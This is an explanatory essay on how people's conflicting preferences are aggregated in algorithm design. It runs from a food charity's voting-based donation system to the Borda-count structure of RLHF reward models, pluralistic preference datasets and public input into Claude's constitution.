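1. She chose between two invented recipients, 40 to 50 times. Software used her choices to estimate how much weight she gave each factor.
2. She wrote a rule of her own, giving points for each factor, and adjusted it after trying it on a few pairs.
3. If her views had changed, she could answer another 50 to 100 pairs to retrain the first model.
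4. She saw both models as graphs, labelled only X and Y, along with their predictions for 50 new pairs. She picked the one that represented her better.

Each participant's learned model scores a potential recipient as β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where each x is the recipient's value on one factor and each β is the weight the participant gives that factor. In the model, how much the participant favors a recipient varies randomly around this score, so she usually prefers the higher-scoring of two recipients.

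Ten of the 15 participants chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rule even though it predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%, because he thought a policy should come from principles and not from case-by-case choices. For one of the charity's employees, the two models disagreed. Comparing the pairs made her think about daily operations, so her learned model gave more weight to travel time, while her written rule favoured poorer areas. She chose the learned model because she found it more realistic. Her case shows that the way researchers ask about values can affect which values they record.

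### Voting by Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how many others voters rank below it. With three options, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, her second gets 1 and her last gets 0. Suppose five models rank three organisations for a donation of bread:

| Models | First choice (2 points) | Second choice (1 point) | Third choice (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
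| Three | Shelter | Pantry | After-school club |
| Two | Pantry | After-school club | Shelter |

The shelter gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 points, the pantry 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and the club 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. The pantry wins because no model ranks it last, even though three of the five models put the shelter first. The Borda count tends to favour options that most voters find acceptable over those that a narrow majority loves and the rest dislike.

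The models' votes were weighted by each stakeholder's role, a decision about power made before any model voted. All but one of the participants who discussed the matter thought that influence should depend on role. On average they gave 46% of the vote to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Participants justified the staff's larger share by citing their knowledge of the whole operation. Even the donors put themselves last or joint last, since their involvement ended when the food left the building. The researchers divided each group's votes evenly among its members, so each employee's model had about 15 votes out of 100, five times as many as the 3 for each recipient organisation's model.

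The researchers also had a statistical reason for using the Borda count. The models correctly predicted their owners' choices between two recipients about 90% of the time. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, asked which voting rules would give the same result with imperfect predictions as with people's true preferences. They assumed that a predicted ranking has a probability proportional to φᵈ, where d is the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order and φ is between 0 and 1, so rankings with more mistakes are less likely.

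They proved that if one option's average Borda score is far enough above another's, the chance that prediction errors reverse the two is at most εⁿ, where n is the number of voters and ε is a small number that shrinks as the required gap widens. The risk therefore falls exponentially as voters are added. They also proved that a large family of rules based on majorities between pairs of options lacks this protection. The proof assumes that the models' errors are independent. If every model fails to account for the same fact, such as a pantry's broken fridge, adding voters will not help. The result is relevant beyond the food charity because other researchers later proved that the standard way of training a chatbot's reward model also follows the Borda count.

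### What the dispatcher saw

For each donation, the screen listed the twelve highest-scoring organisations, and a dispatcher made the final choice. Each entry showed the organisation's Borda score beside the maximum possible score, which gave some idea of how far the models agreed. It also showed how each of the four stakeholder groups had ranked the organisation on average. A yellow highlight marked any factor, such as local poverty, on which the organisation was in the top 10% of recipients.

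The scores and group rankings explain the vote faithfully because they come from the calculation that produced the recommendation. The highlights are less reliable. An organisation may be in a very poor area but be on the list because the drive is short. To find out whether poverty made the difference, a dispatcher would have to change the poverty figure and run the vote again. The group averages can also hide disagreement, since one volunteer's model stressed travel time while another gave equal weight to recipients' needs.

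The researchers chose this design so that participants could see what their work had achieved and dispatchers could use the results, not to satisfy a legal right to an explanation. Making the models explainable did not reduce their accuracy, because the simple weighted sums predicted people's choices better than the neural networks and decision trees the team also tried. That may not hold for a system with hundreds of factors, which *WeBuildAI* left to future research.

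### Comparison with past decisions

The researchers ran the finished algorithm, with all 23 models, on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
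| Gini index (0 = all equal, 100 = one takes everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income where the food went | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas without making drives longer. Picking recipients at random would have spread it more evenly still, with a Gini index of 32, but would have ignored need and distance.

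These figures come from a simulation that accounted for opening hours and the types of food an organisation accepted, but not everything else that constrained the dispatchers, so the gains might have been smaller in practice. The comparison also cannot show how much the voting contributed, because dispatchers worked partly from memory and any program that considered every eligible organisation might have spread the food more widely. A fairer test of participation would have included a formula written by the staff alone.

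### What participants said about fairness

Every participant said that the charity's openness and its inclusion of several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer to them. One volunteer called it "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk" working it out alone. Nearly everyone was glad that a person still made the final decision, since a dispatcher might know, for example, that one organisation makes peach pies.

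Participants also learned from seeing how others' models voted. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. When one employee saw that many did not, she began to wonder whether she had been hearing only from those who complained. Staff also found that they disagreed with each other about whether to favour large or mid-sized organisations. Seven participants wanted the screen to show each group's first choice as well, because that choice often did not make the top twelve.

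Transparency did not increase everyone's trust. One volunteer saw that the staff's models gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She still thought the algorithm was fair, because everyone had helped to build it, but she trusted the charity less. Her reaction was a reasonable response to accurate information, so developers cannot assume that transparency will win people over.

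The researchers interviewed a few willing people who had got to know them over several months, so favourable answers are not surprising. The participants also agreed on a good deal. Every group's average model put distance among its top three factors and favoured organisations in greater need, and participants mostly disagreed about how much weight each factor should get. The project shows that voting models can settle such differences, but it did not test them on people with opposed convictions.

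### Value sensitive design

The project drew on participatory design, which began in Scandinavia in the 1960s to involve workers in planning their jobs and workplaces. Value sensitive design, a related tradition that Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed from the 1990s, asks designers to consider human values throughout the making of a technology. It considers both direct stakeholders, who use the technology, and indirect stakeholders, who do not use it but are affected by it. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) reports the objection that including both groups makes participatory design unmanageably large.

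Other researchers had already adapted value sensitive design to algorithms in a five-step process, which they applied to Wikipedia's automated editing programs. Designers began by studying the stakeholders and ended by checking the algorithm's acceptance, accuracy and effects, but they interpreted people's opinions and made the trade-offs themselves. Lee and colleagues wanted stakeholders to make those trade-offs directly. Stakeholders did set the weights on the factors, but the researchers still chose the factors and the voting rule. By the standards of value sensitive design, the project served the people who handled the food much better than the people who ate it.

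### Virtual democracy and the Moral Machine

The algorithm used a method called virtual democracy, in which software learns a model of each person's preferences, predicts how that person would vote on a new decision and combines the predicted votes. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) first applied this method on a large scale, using answers from a website called the Moral Machine.

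The Moral Machine site asked visitors what a driverless car should do when an accident was unavoidable. For example, a car whose brakes have failed might hit a wall and kill its three passengers, one of them a young girl, or swerve and kill an athlete and his dog who are crossing on a red light. The site ran in ten languages, and *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports that it collected 40 million decisions. Millions of people took part, from 233 countries and territories. Countries fell into three broad clusters, which the researchers called western, eastern and southern. People in the southern cluster, for instance, more strongly favoured saving the young over the old than people in the eastern cluster did. According to MIT News, answers did not differ markedly by age, education, income, politics or religion.

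Noothigattu and colleagues used about 18 million of these comparisons, from 1.3 million people. They learned a model for each person, then merged the models into one because a car in an emergency has no time to query more than a million. The merged model cannot preserve the differences between clusters. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) points out that the individual models were also weak, since each respondent had made only 13 comparisons. The food charity had only 23 voters and could wait five seconds for a recommendation, so it could keep every model separate.

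A common objection to the Moral Machine is that its respondents had no stake in the answers. They were website visitors judging accidents that would probably never happen to them, whereas the charity's participants would have to drive the distances and hand out the food. But having no stake can also be an advantage. In Weidinger and colleagues' veil-of-ignorance experiments, people who did not know their own position chose more impartially. A pantry manager, by contrast, has an obvious interest in how much the algorithm favours pantries like hers. Lee and colleagues thought that cheating would be very hard, because one model affects many unpredictable decisions, but they had not tested this.

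*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that a survey of a region's preferences does not show that those preferences are ethical. If respondents favoured one race over another, an accurate model of their preferences would too, and designers who removed race from the questions would be making their own ethical choice. The charity's researchers made such a choice when they withheld the organisations' types and addresses.

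### Whether people give the same answer twice

Virtual democracy also assumes that people's choices are steady enough to model. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people which of two invented patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some pairs appeared repeatedly, with only the layout changed. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, answers to easy pairs were about 99% stable, but on the three controversial pairs, people departed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time.

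People took longer over the answers that broke their pattern, which suggests that carelessness was not the cause. They wavered most when a model of their choices gave the two patients similar scores. The researchers also trained a separate model on each session. Models of the same person from different days agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. Someone following a perfectly consistent rule would have produced models that agreed about 89% of the time, so the models' imprecision explains only part of the disagreement between models of the same person.

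*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, supports these findings. It analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Some came to rely on fewer factors as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered or because they were tired. For the least steady group, individual models made wrong predictions about 16 percentage points more often than for the steadiest group, and tended to become less accurate over time.

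Choices alone cannot show whether a person has changed her mind for good reason. If two patients are on a par in Chang's sense, she may pick differently on different days without any change in her values. Both kidney studies asked members of the public with nothing at stake, so doctors or patients might choose more consistently. The charity's method handled this problem better than a single survey would have. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. While writing a rule, the volunteer decided that size should not count, and then retrained the model. But three employees hold 46 of the 100 votes, so averaging over many voters protects less against wavering.

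### What became of the approach

*WeBuildAI* described a trial in daily use as the next step, and its results come from a simulation and interviews. Later work on donated food has not always used voting. *Automating Food Drop* (2024) describes a system that matches rejected truckloads with food banks, a task in which a manager's decisions had produced a similar skew. The system compares two candidate food banks and takes account of how much each has already received. This load-balancing method is simpler to run, but the food banks do not each contribute a model of what is fair.

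Virtual democracy has also moved from simple weighted sums to language models. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) trained six of them on volunteers' choices between policy proposals. The models captured differences between citizens that party loyalty alone would have missed, and adding their predictions to a sample of real answers gave better estimates of what the whole population wanted. But such models are much harder to inspect than the charity's graphs of eight factors. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) pointed out that the earlier systems were also limited to ranking options already supplied, whereas a language model can write new ones.

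Researchers still disagree about whether to vote on every decision. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) notes that voting on each decision separately, as the charity does, can produce a series of decisions that no single rule would produce. It proposes combining everyone's weights into one set and using that set for every decision. A charity could publish those weights as its policy, though people would no longer see how their own models had voted on a particular donation. The same method can combine the parts of a chatbot's reward model that represent different users' preferences.

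## Training chatbots on the preferences of people who disagree

The food charity kept a separate model of each participant's views and used these models to cast votes on every donation. Chatbot developers usually merge people's views much earlier. They have raters, who may number hundreds or thousands, choose between AI replies, then fit a single reward model to all the choices and use it to train the chatbot. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

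The reward model usually receives the request and the reply but not the rater's identity. Suppose a widow tells a chatbot that she is struggling with her loss. A religious rater may prefer a reply that draws on faith, while a secular rater prefers one about time and friends. Each rater may be consistent, but their pooled choices look like those of one inconsistent person.

### One score for a divided public

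Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the scores of two replies into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Here r(a) is the reward, or score, of reply a. Two replies with equal rewards each win half of their comparisons, and a reply whose reward is one point higher than the other's wins about 73%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

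The formula suits a single rater who sometimes makes mistakes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree, the fitted rewards rank replies by Borda count, the voting rule that the food charity's researchers chose deliberately. Here, a reply's Borda score is its average win rate against all the replies it could be compared with. The result applies to any "hidden context", their term for whatever influences a rater's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as her religion or income.

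*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. At the best fit, raising or lowering any single reward slightly does not improve the fit. With the Bradley–Terry formula, this happens exactly when the share of comparisons the model predicts each reply will win equals the share it actually won, which is its Borda score. The predicted share rises with the reply's reward, along the same curve for every reply, so a reply with a higher reward must also have a higher Borda score.

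A chatbot could give the widow one of three replies. Reply A offers secular comfort, reply C speaks mainly of faith, and reply B mixes the two. Secular users, who make up 55% of the total, rank the replies A, B, C but would hardly mind any of them. The other 45% are religious and rank them C, B, A, and reply A is worthless to them. The table shows how much each group values each reply, as a utility between 0 and 1.

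| Reply | Utility to the 55% | Utility to the 45% | Borda score | Fitted reward | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.765 |
| C | 0.8 | 1 | 0.45 | −0.13 | 0.89 |

If each label records only which reply the rater prefers, A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and 55% with C, so its Borda score is 0.55. The formula cannot reproduce both win rates exactly, and predicts 53% against B and 57% against C, which average to 55%, as the proof requires. A gets the highest reward and C the lowest. Average utility gives the opposite order, because C scores 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.89 and A only 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.55. The labels give a secular rater's slight preference the same weight as a religious rater's strong one.

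A better way of fitting the rewards would not solve this. Suppose instead that the secular users cared a great deal and the religious users hardly at all. The labels would be identical, but A would now have the highest average utility. For this reason, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved, no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, however many it has. Their example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the American aid programme for students on low incomes, so the chatbot learns to leave them out, even though the few who need them lose a great deal.

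Average utility is also a contestable measure. It assumes that a score of 0.6 means the same for a believer as for an atheist, and that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, which a pluralist may deny. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count leans towards widely acceptable options, which has some merit by comparison, though Halpern and colleagues note the common complaint that it favours bland replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

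### Tactical raters and near-copies

Reward models also share the Borda count's known weaknesses. One is that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the religious raters in the example falsely marked B as better than C, B would win 45% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C. Its Borda score would rise to 0.725, and the chatbot would learn to give B, which these raters value at 0.6, instead of A, which they value at 0. However, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that nobody gains by lying if raters make no errors and the finished model gives each reply about as often as the labels favour it, instead of always giving the top one.

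The result also depends on which replies are in the pool. Suppose someone adds a paraphrase of C that everybody finds slightly worse. C beats its paraphrase every time, so C's average rises to 0.63 and overtakes A's, though nobody's view of A or C has changed. Language models produce many such near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies that resemble many others, but somebody has to define how similar two replies must be to count as near-copies.

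The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each reply any score. Real reward models must also score replies that no rater has seen, so their scores depend on features that replies share. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model which adds up weighted features can rank one reply below another even when every rater prefers it. The proof does not show that this is common.

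### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a ratio called distortion to measure how much users can lose when a chatbot learns from comparisons instead of utilities. A training method's distortion is the highest average utility that any chatbot could have given its users, divided by the average utility that the trained chatbot gives them, in the worst case for that method. A perfect method has a distortion of 1. In the example, the ratio is 0.89 / 0.55, or about 1.6. If labels record only who prefers what, and not how strongly, the ratio can be far higher in other examples, and the Borda count's distortion is infinite, because the majority may care almost nothing about the winner while the minority cares a great deal about the loser.

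Gölz and colleagues reach less pessimistic results by assuming that people's choices are noisy. Each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to her own utilities multiplied by a number β. She nearly always picks the better reply when the difference matters to her, but only a little more than half the time when it does not, so the frequency of her errors indicates how much she cares. If β is 5 in the example, a secular rater prefers A to C only 73% of the time, while a religious rater prefers C to A 99% of the time. A then wins 41% of its comparisons with C, and C comes first by Borda count. If β is 20, people err much less, so their errors reveal less about how much they care, and A comes first again.

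Their bounds therefore grow with β. If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2, or about 2.5 when β is 5. To prove this, they imagine a small minority that loves one reply and doesn't care about the rest, and a large majority that slightly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes, every reply wins exactly half of its comparisons, so no method can tell from the data which one has the highest average utility.

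RLHF does worse than this minimum. If the chatbot can give its top-scoring reply every time, the distortion grows at least in proportion to β and at most in proportion to β². For a β of 5, the upper bound is about 6.4. In practice, developers keep the trained chatbot close to the model they started from, and under that limit RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially. The exponential growth occurs when the replies that raters compare differ greatly from those the starting model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether it can also occur when the two match.

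An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback does achieve the minimum. It looks for a chatbot whose replies would win, on average, at least half of their comparisons with any rival's replies, and it does not assign each reply a single score. When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the chatbot gives each of the three replies some of the time. But this would not help the widow in the original example. With error-free labels, A beats both rivals 55% to 45%, so Nash learning also gives A every time.

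A better method cannot recover how strongly raters feel if the labels don't record it. Halpern and colleagues survey ways to collect more of this information. Under certain conditions, two comparisons from each rater, instead of one, are enough to work out the types of people in a population and their proportions. Asking raters to pick the best of three replies can also help, as can recording how long they take to decide. These bounds all concern the worst case and don't measure how well any actual chatbot serves its users.

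### Replies too alike to reveal a difference

Raters can only choose among the replies they are shown. If all four replies to the widow are secular, a religious rater cannot record what she wants. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that this happens routinely. The researchers, most of them at Meta, compared what 15,000 people wanted from chatbots with what 21 leading language models of the time produced.

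The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four replies in a local language. One was the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers selected the other three by hand so that two took opposite sides on some value and the third was balanced.

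Most of the prompts tested two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had identified in worldwide surveys. One contrasts traditional and religious values with secular and rational ones. The other contrasts "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, with "self-expression" values, which put individual autonomy first. The researchers scored each choice 1, ½ or 0 on its dimension and averaged each person's scores.

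In all five countries the average scores were near the balanced position, but many people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. Some of that spread must be chance, because each person's two scores together rested on only about 14 choices. The models varied far less. When they answered the same prompts freely in English, nearly all their scores were both secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring model. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models leaned towards traditional and survival values.

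The main analysis left out every choice of the default Llama reply, so it shows which values people favoured among the hand-picked replies, but not how satisfied they were with the usual ones. The 41% therefore does not mean that the other 59% disliked their chatbots.

Developers normally get candidate replies by asking one or more models the same question several times. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature did not reliably make the values expressed in the replies more varied. On average, only 15% of sets of four replies included one expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. The models could write such replies when asked but seldom did by default.

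The researchers' solution was negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of reply makes similar replies less likely in the same set. To do this, they asked a single model to write all four replies at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Although the instruction names no particular values, the share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a survival reply rose to 53%.

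The researchers then tested whether such sets make better training data. They paired prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset of people's choices between chatbot replies, with three kinds of candidates: repeated replies from one model, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, or one model's negatively correlated replies. GPT-4o, standing in for the raters, picked the reply that best fitted a given value, such as tradition. The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices, and GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's replies fitted the value better than the original model's.

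With ordinary candidates, the trained models won little more than half the time, even when the candidates came from 21 models. With negatively correlated candidates, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. Learning improved even for secular and self-expression values, which were already common. This is because a model learns nothing about secularism from a comparison between two secular replies.

This is strong evidence that the choice of candidates was preventing the model from learning. GPT-4o had the same role in every condition, so its errors are unlikely to explain the gap. But GPT-4o chose according to one value at a time, so while the experiment shows that the data can teach a model a value, it leaves open whether people with mixed and sometimes inconsistent values would be happier with the result.

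### Community Alignment, PRISM and PLURAL

Zhang and colleagues used the new sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of human choices, and presented it at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. Its raters came from the same five countries as the survey's respondents. In the first exchange of each conversation, three of the four replies came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was Llama's default. For 44% of the comparisons, the rater explained her choice in her own words.

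The table gives their comparison with two earlier datasets. Anthropic published HH-RLHF in 2022, and Kirk and colleagues released PRISM in 2024.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Links each choice to a rater | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median conversations per rater | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
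| Prompts that at least ten raters judged | None | None | 2,582 |

PRISM improved on HH-RLHF by recording who made each choice and by seeking out conversations about values. However, only one person judged each of its prompts, so researchers cannot tell whether two raters disagree or answered different questions. Community Alignment includes prompts that ten or more people judged, which lets researchers check this. It also has more conversations per person, which helps researchers model individuals. But its raters are still paid workers from five countries, and only 2,215 of them belong to the subsets that balance age, gender and ethnicity.

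In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tried to cover more of the world by using the existing Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries. They turned the survey answers for 25 of those countries into about 500,000 artificial training examples, each pairing a reply that fits the survey answer with one that does not. Training on these examples brought a model's answers up to 27.7% closer to a target country's values. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the adapted model's replies more representative of their national values than the original model's.

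PLURAL is cheaper to extend than Community Alignment because nobody has to compare replies, and it draws on better samples. Its weakness is that the survey respondents never saw the replies. Someone who told an interviewer that religion matters to her may still want only practical advice from a chatbot. The tests also mostly measure how well a model fits a country as a whole. A reply that represents India well on average may not suit an Indian atheist, even though the examples preserve some of the variety within each country.

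### Reward models that record disagreement

A developer may have no information about the raters, as with HH-RLHF. For this case, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. For example, the reward model might learn a mean and a spread. A wide spread suggests that some unrecorded difference between raters, or between the instructions they followed, affects how they judge the reply.

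The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF because it contains a known conflict. Some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, and the researchers mixed the two sets without labeling which was which. In one version of the method, the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the mixture, a drop that revealed the conflict.

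Next they used pairs of replies to jailbreaks, requests that try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model, trained on the mixture, preferred the harmful reply in 25% of pairs. When they judged each reply by a score near the bottom of its range, the best version preferred the harmful reply in 13% of pairs. Accuracy at picking the more helpful reply to harmless requests fell only from 68% to 66%.

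The conflict in this test was between two instructions rather than two communities. Applied to religious and secular raters, the same cautious rule would mark down any reply that either group strongly disliked. That might protect a minority, but it could also push the chatbot towards inoffensive replies that nobody much wants. The method also detects disagreement without identifying who holds which view, so it cannot by itself give the widow a reply that suits her.

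### Protecting the people who lose most

Developers can also train a chatbot to maximise the utility of whichever group fares worst, rather than the average utility. A 2024 method called MaxMin-RLHF is designed to do this. In the widow example, the worse-off group gets a utility of 0 from reply A, 0.6 from B and 0.8 from C, so C is the best reply by this measure.

Wojtowicz and colleagues treat that rule as the extreme case of a welfare floor, a level below which no person's welfare may fall. The developer maximises average utility subject to the floor. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary averaging with extra weight for exactly those people who would otherwise fall below the floor. They measure each person's welfare against a model that picks between replies at random, so someone with negative welfare would be better off with the random model.

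They calculated the effects for 2,387 raters from Community Alignment, representing each rater by her preferences over 15 features of a reply. Ordinary RLHF and maximising average welfare both left some raters worse off than random choice would have. A floor removed that harm but lowered average welfare, and a stricter floor lowered it further. Most of this loss came from protecting a few people whose preferences clashed with everybody else's.

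The same calculation gave a different result on the food charity's data because the charity's participants disagreed mostly about how much each factor should count, while Community Alignment's raters often wanted opposite things. This helps explain why the charity could find a compromise acceptable to nearly all its participants, and why a chatbot developer may not be able to.

Nobody trained a chatbot in this study, and the results depend on the assumption that a weighted sum of features captures what each person wants. To set a floor, the developer must also know each person's preferences, or at least each group's, and decide whose losses count. Under a purely mathematical floor, someone who is worse off only because a chatbot won't insult her neighbours would have a claim to protection.

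### Matching the spread of opinion

A model can also learn to reproduce the whole range of a population's answers, which is the aim of distributional pluralism. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small Llama model on American opinion polls. In one question, 53.8% of respondents wanted more education spending to be a top federal priority, 34% called it important but not a top priority, and the rest ranked it lower or opposed it. The training rewarded the model for giving each answer a probability that matched the share of respondents who chose it.

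The method worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions. On questions the model had not seen, the average distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match. Adjusting the model's temperature alone reduced the distance only to 0.17. Training on one topic also improved the model's answers on another when opinions on the two were related, as with politics and trust in institutions.

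Open-ended questions were much harder. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which ask for things like "something people read" and have answers from 100 people. Before training, the model gave none of those answers on about 30% of the questions. After training, it still failed on 20% of new ones. The training also had side effects that Jo calls unpredictable, including a loss of creative ability. This was a workshop paper, and its model had only a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots have, so larger models may do better. The side effects are still a reason to test a model on unrelated tasks after training it to match a poll.

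### Training on one group at a time, and the effect on safety

When a developer knows who the raters are, the simplest remedy is to train a separate model for each group or tell one model which group it is serving. This raises a safety concern because groups may disagree about which replies are harmful. Ali, Zhao and colleagues studied this question in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026). They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The replies came from a model without safety training so that some would be offensive.

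Raters disagreed about the same reply in about 85% of cases. Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The researchers then trained seven open models on the ratings of one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Training on liberal or White participants' ratings raised emotional awareness by about 5 points compared with training on conservative or Black participants' ratings, respectively.

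These figures do not show that some groups give better feedback. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored all the trained models, and the researchers checked its scores against expert judgements. If its scores for emotional awareness are closer to White liberals' judgements than to other groups', models trained on White liberals' ratings will do better for that reason alone. The researchers did not ask each group to judge the model trained on its own ratings, which would be the most important test for pluralism. Members of the same group also disagreed with each other. Agreement about toxicity within each group ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

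The way the researchers combined conflicting ratings made a larger difference than the choice of group:

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | 0.229 |
| Majority rating for each reply | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating, chosen at random | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's rating. Ali and colleagues conclude that including dissenting views improves safety and that developers don't have to choose between the two. The table supports the narrower conclusion that much of what a simple vote loses is how strongly people feel, as in the widow example. Training only on unanimous replies discards most of the data, which would weaken any method. Averaging hides who disagreed, yet it did almost as well as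 keeping every rating. Both methods preserve the degree of concern, whereas a majority vote discards one rater's "strongly agree" when two others choose "disagree". Ratings on a five-point scale also reduced toxicity 22% more than yes-or-no ratings.

The researchers found a trade-off between values. Models trained only to reduce toxicity improved by 0.243 on that measure, but models trained for both low toxicity and emotional awareness improved by only 0.159. Emotional awareness rose by about the same amount either way. The choice of algorithm also mattered. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of replies without a separate reward model, cut toxicity about eight times as much as another algorithm did with the same ratings. A developer can therefore recruit a balanced panel of raters and still lose much of their feedback by choosing a less effective algorithm.

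## Public input to the written rules for Claude and ChatGPT

Preference data shows which reply people chose but seldom why, and nobody can tell what a reward model favours by reading it. Written rules are in ordinary language, so people who have never trained a model can read them and object. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) prefers written principles to the "opaque choices" of paid raters for this reason. But developers usually write the rules themselves, and outsiders can only comment afterwards.

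Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025 each asked roughly 1,000 people outside the company what rules its chatbot should follow. Anthropic's participants proposed rules and voted on them. OpenAI's participants ranked chatbot replies, and researchers compared the rankings with OpenAI's existing rules.

### Training a model on written principles

Anthropic calls its method Constitutional AI and its list of principles a constitution. The model writes two replies to the same request. An AI model then picks the reply that better fits one of the principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Many such picks form preference data, which developers use to train a reward model just as they would use human choices. In the 2023 experiment, the constitution governed the training on harmful requests, while human raters still supplied the data on helpfulness.

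Anthropic's staff had already written a constitution for its Claude models, drawing on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the practices of online safety teams and principles from other organisations. The experiment tested what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles instead.

### From votes to principles

Anthropic ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public involvement in technology. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe recruiting 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match by race because the survey company's tools did not track it. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

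Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements that other participants have written. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the invitation they saw: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The researchers then turned the votes into a constitution.

1. They posted 21 statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Others were chosen for variety, and included one about marginalised communities and one about free speech.
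2. Each participant voted on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding her own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.
4. Software sorted participants into two groups, of 708 and 386 people, according to how they had voted. It then scored each statement by its support in both groups.
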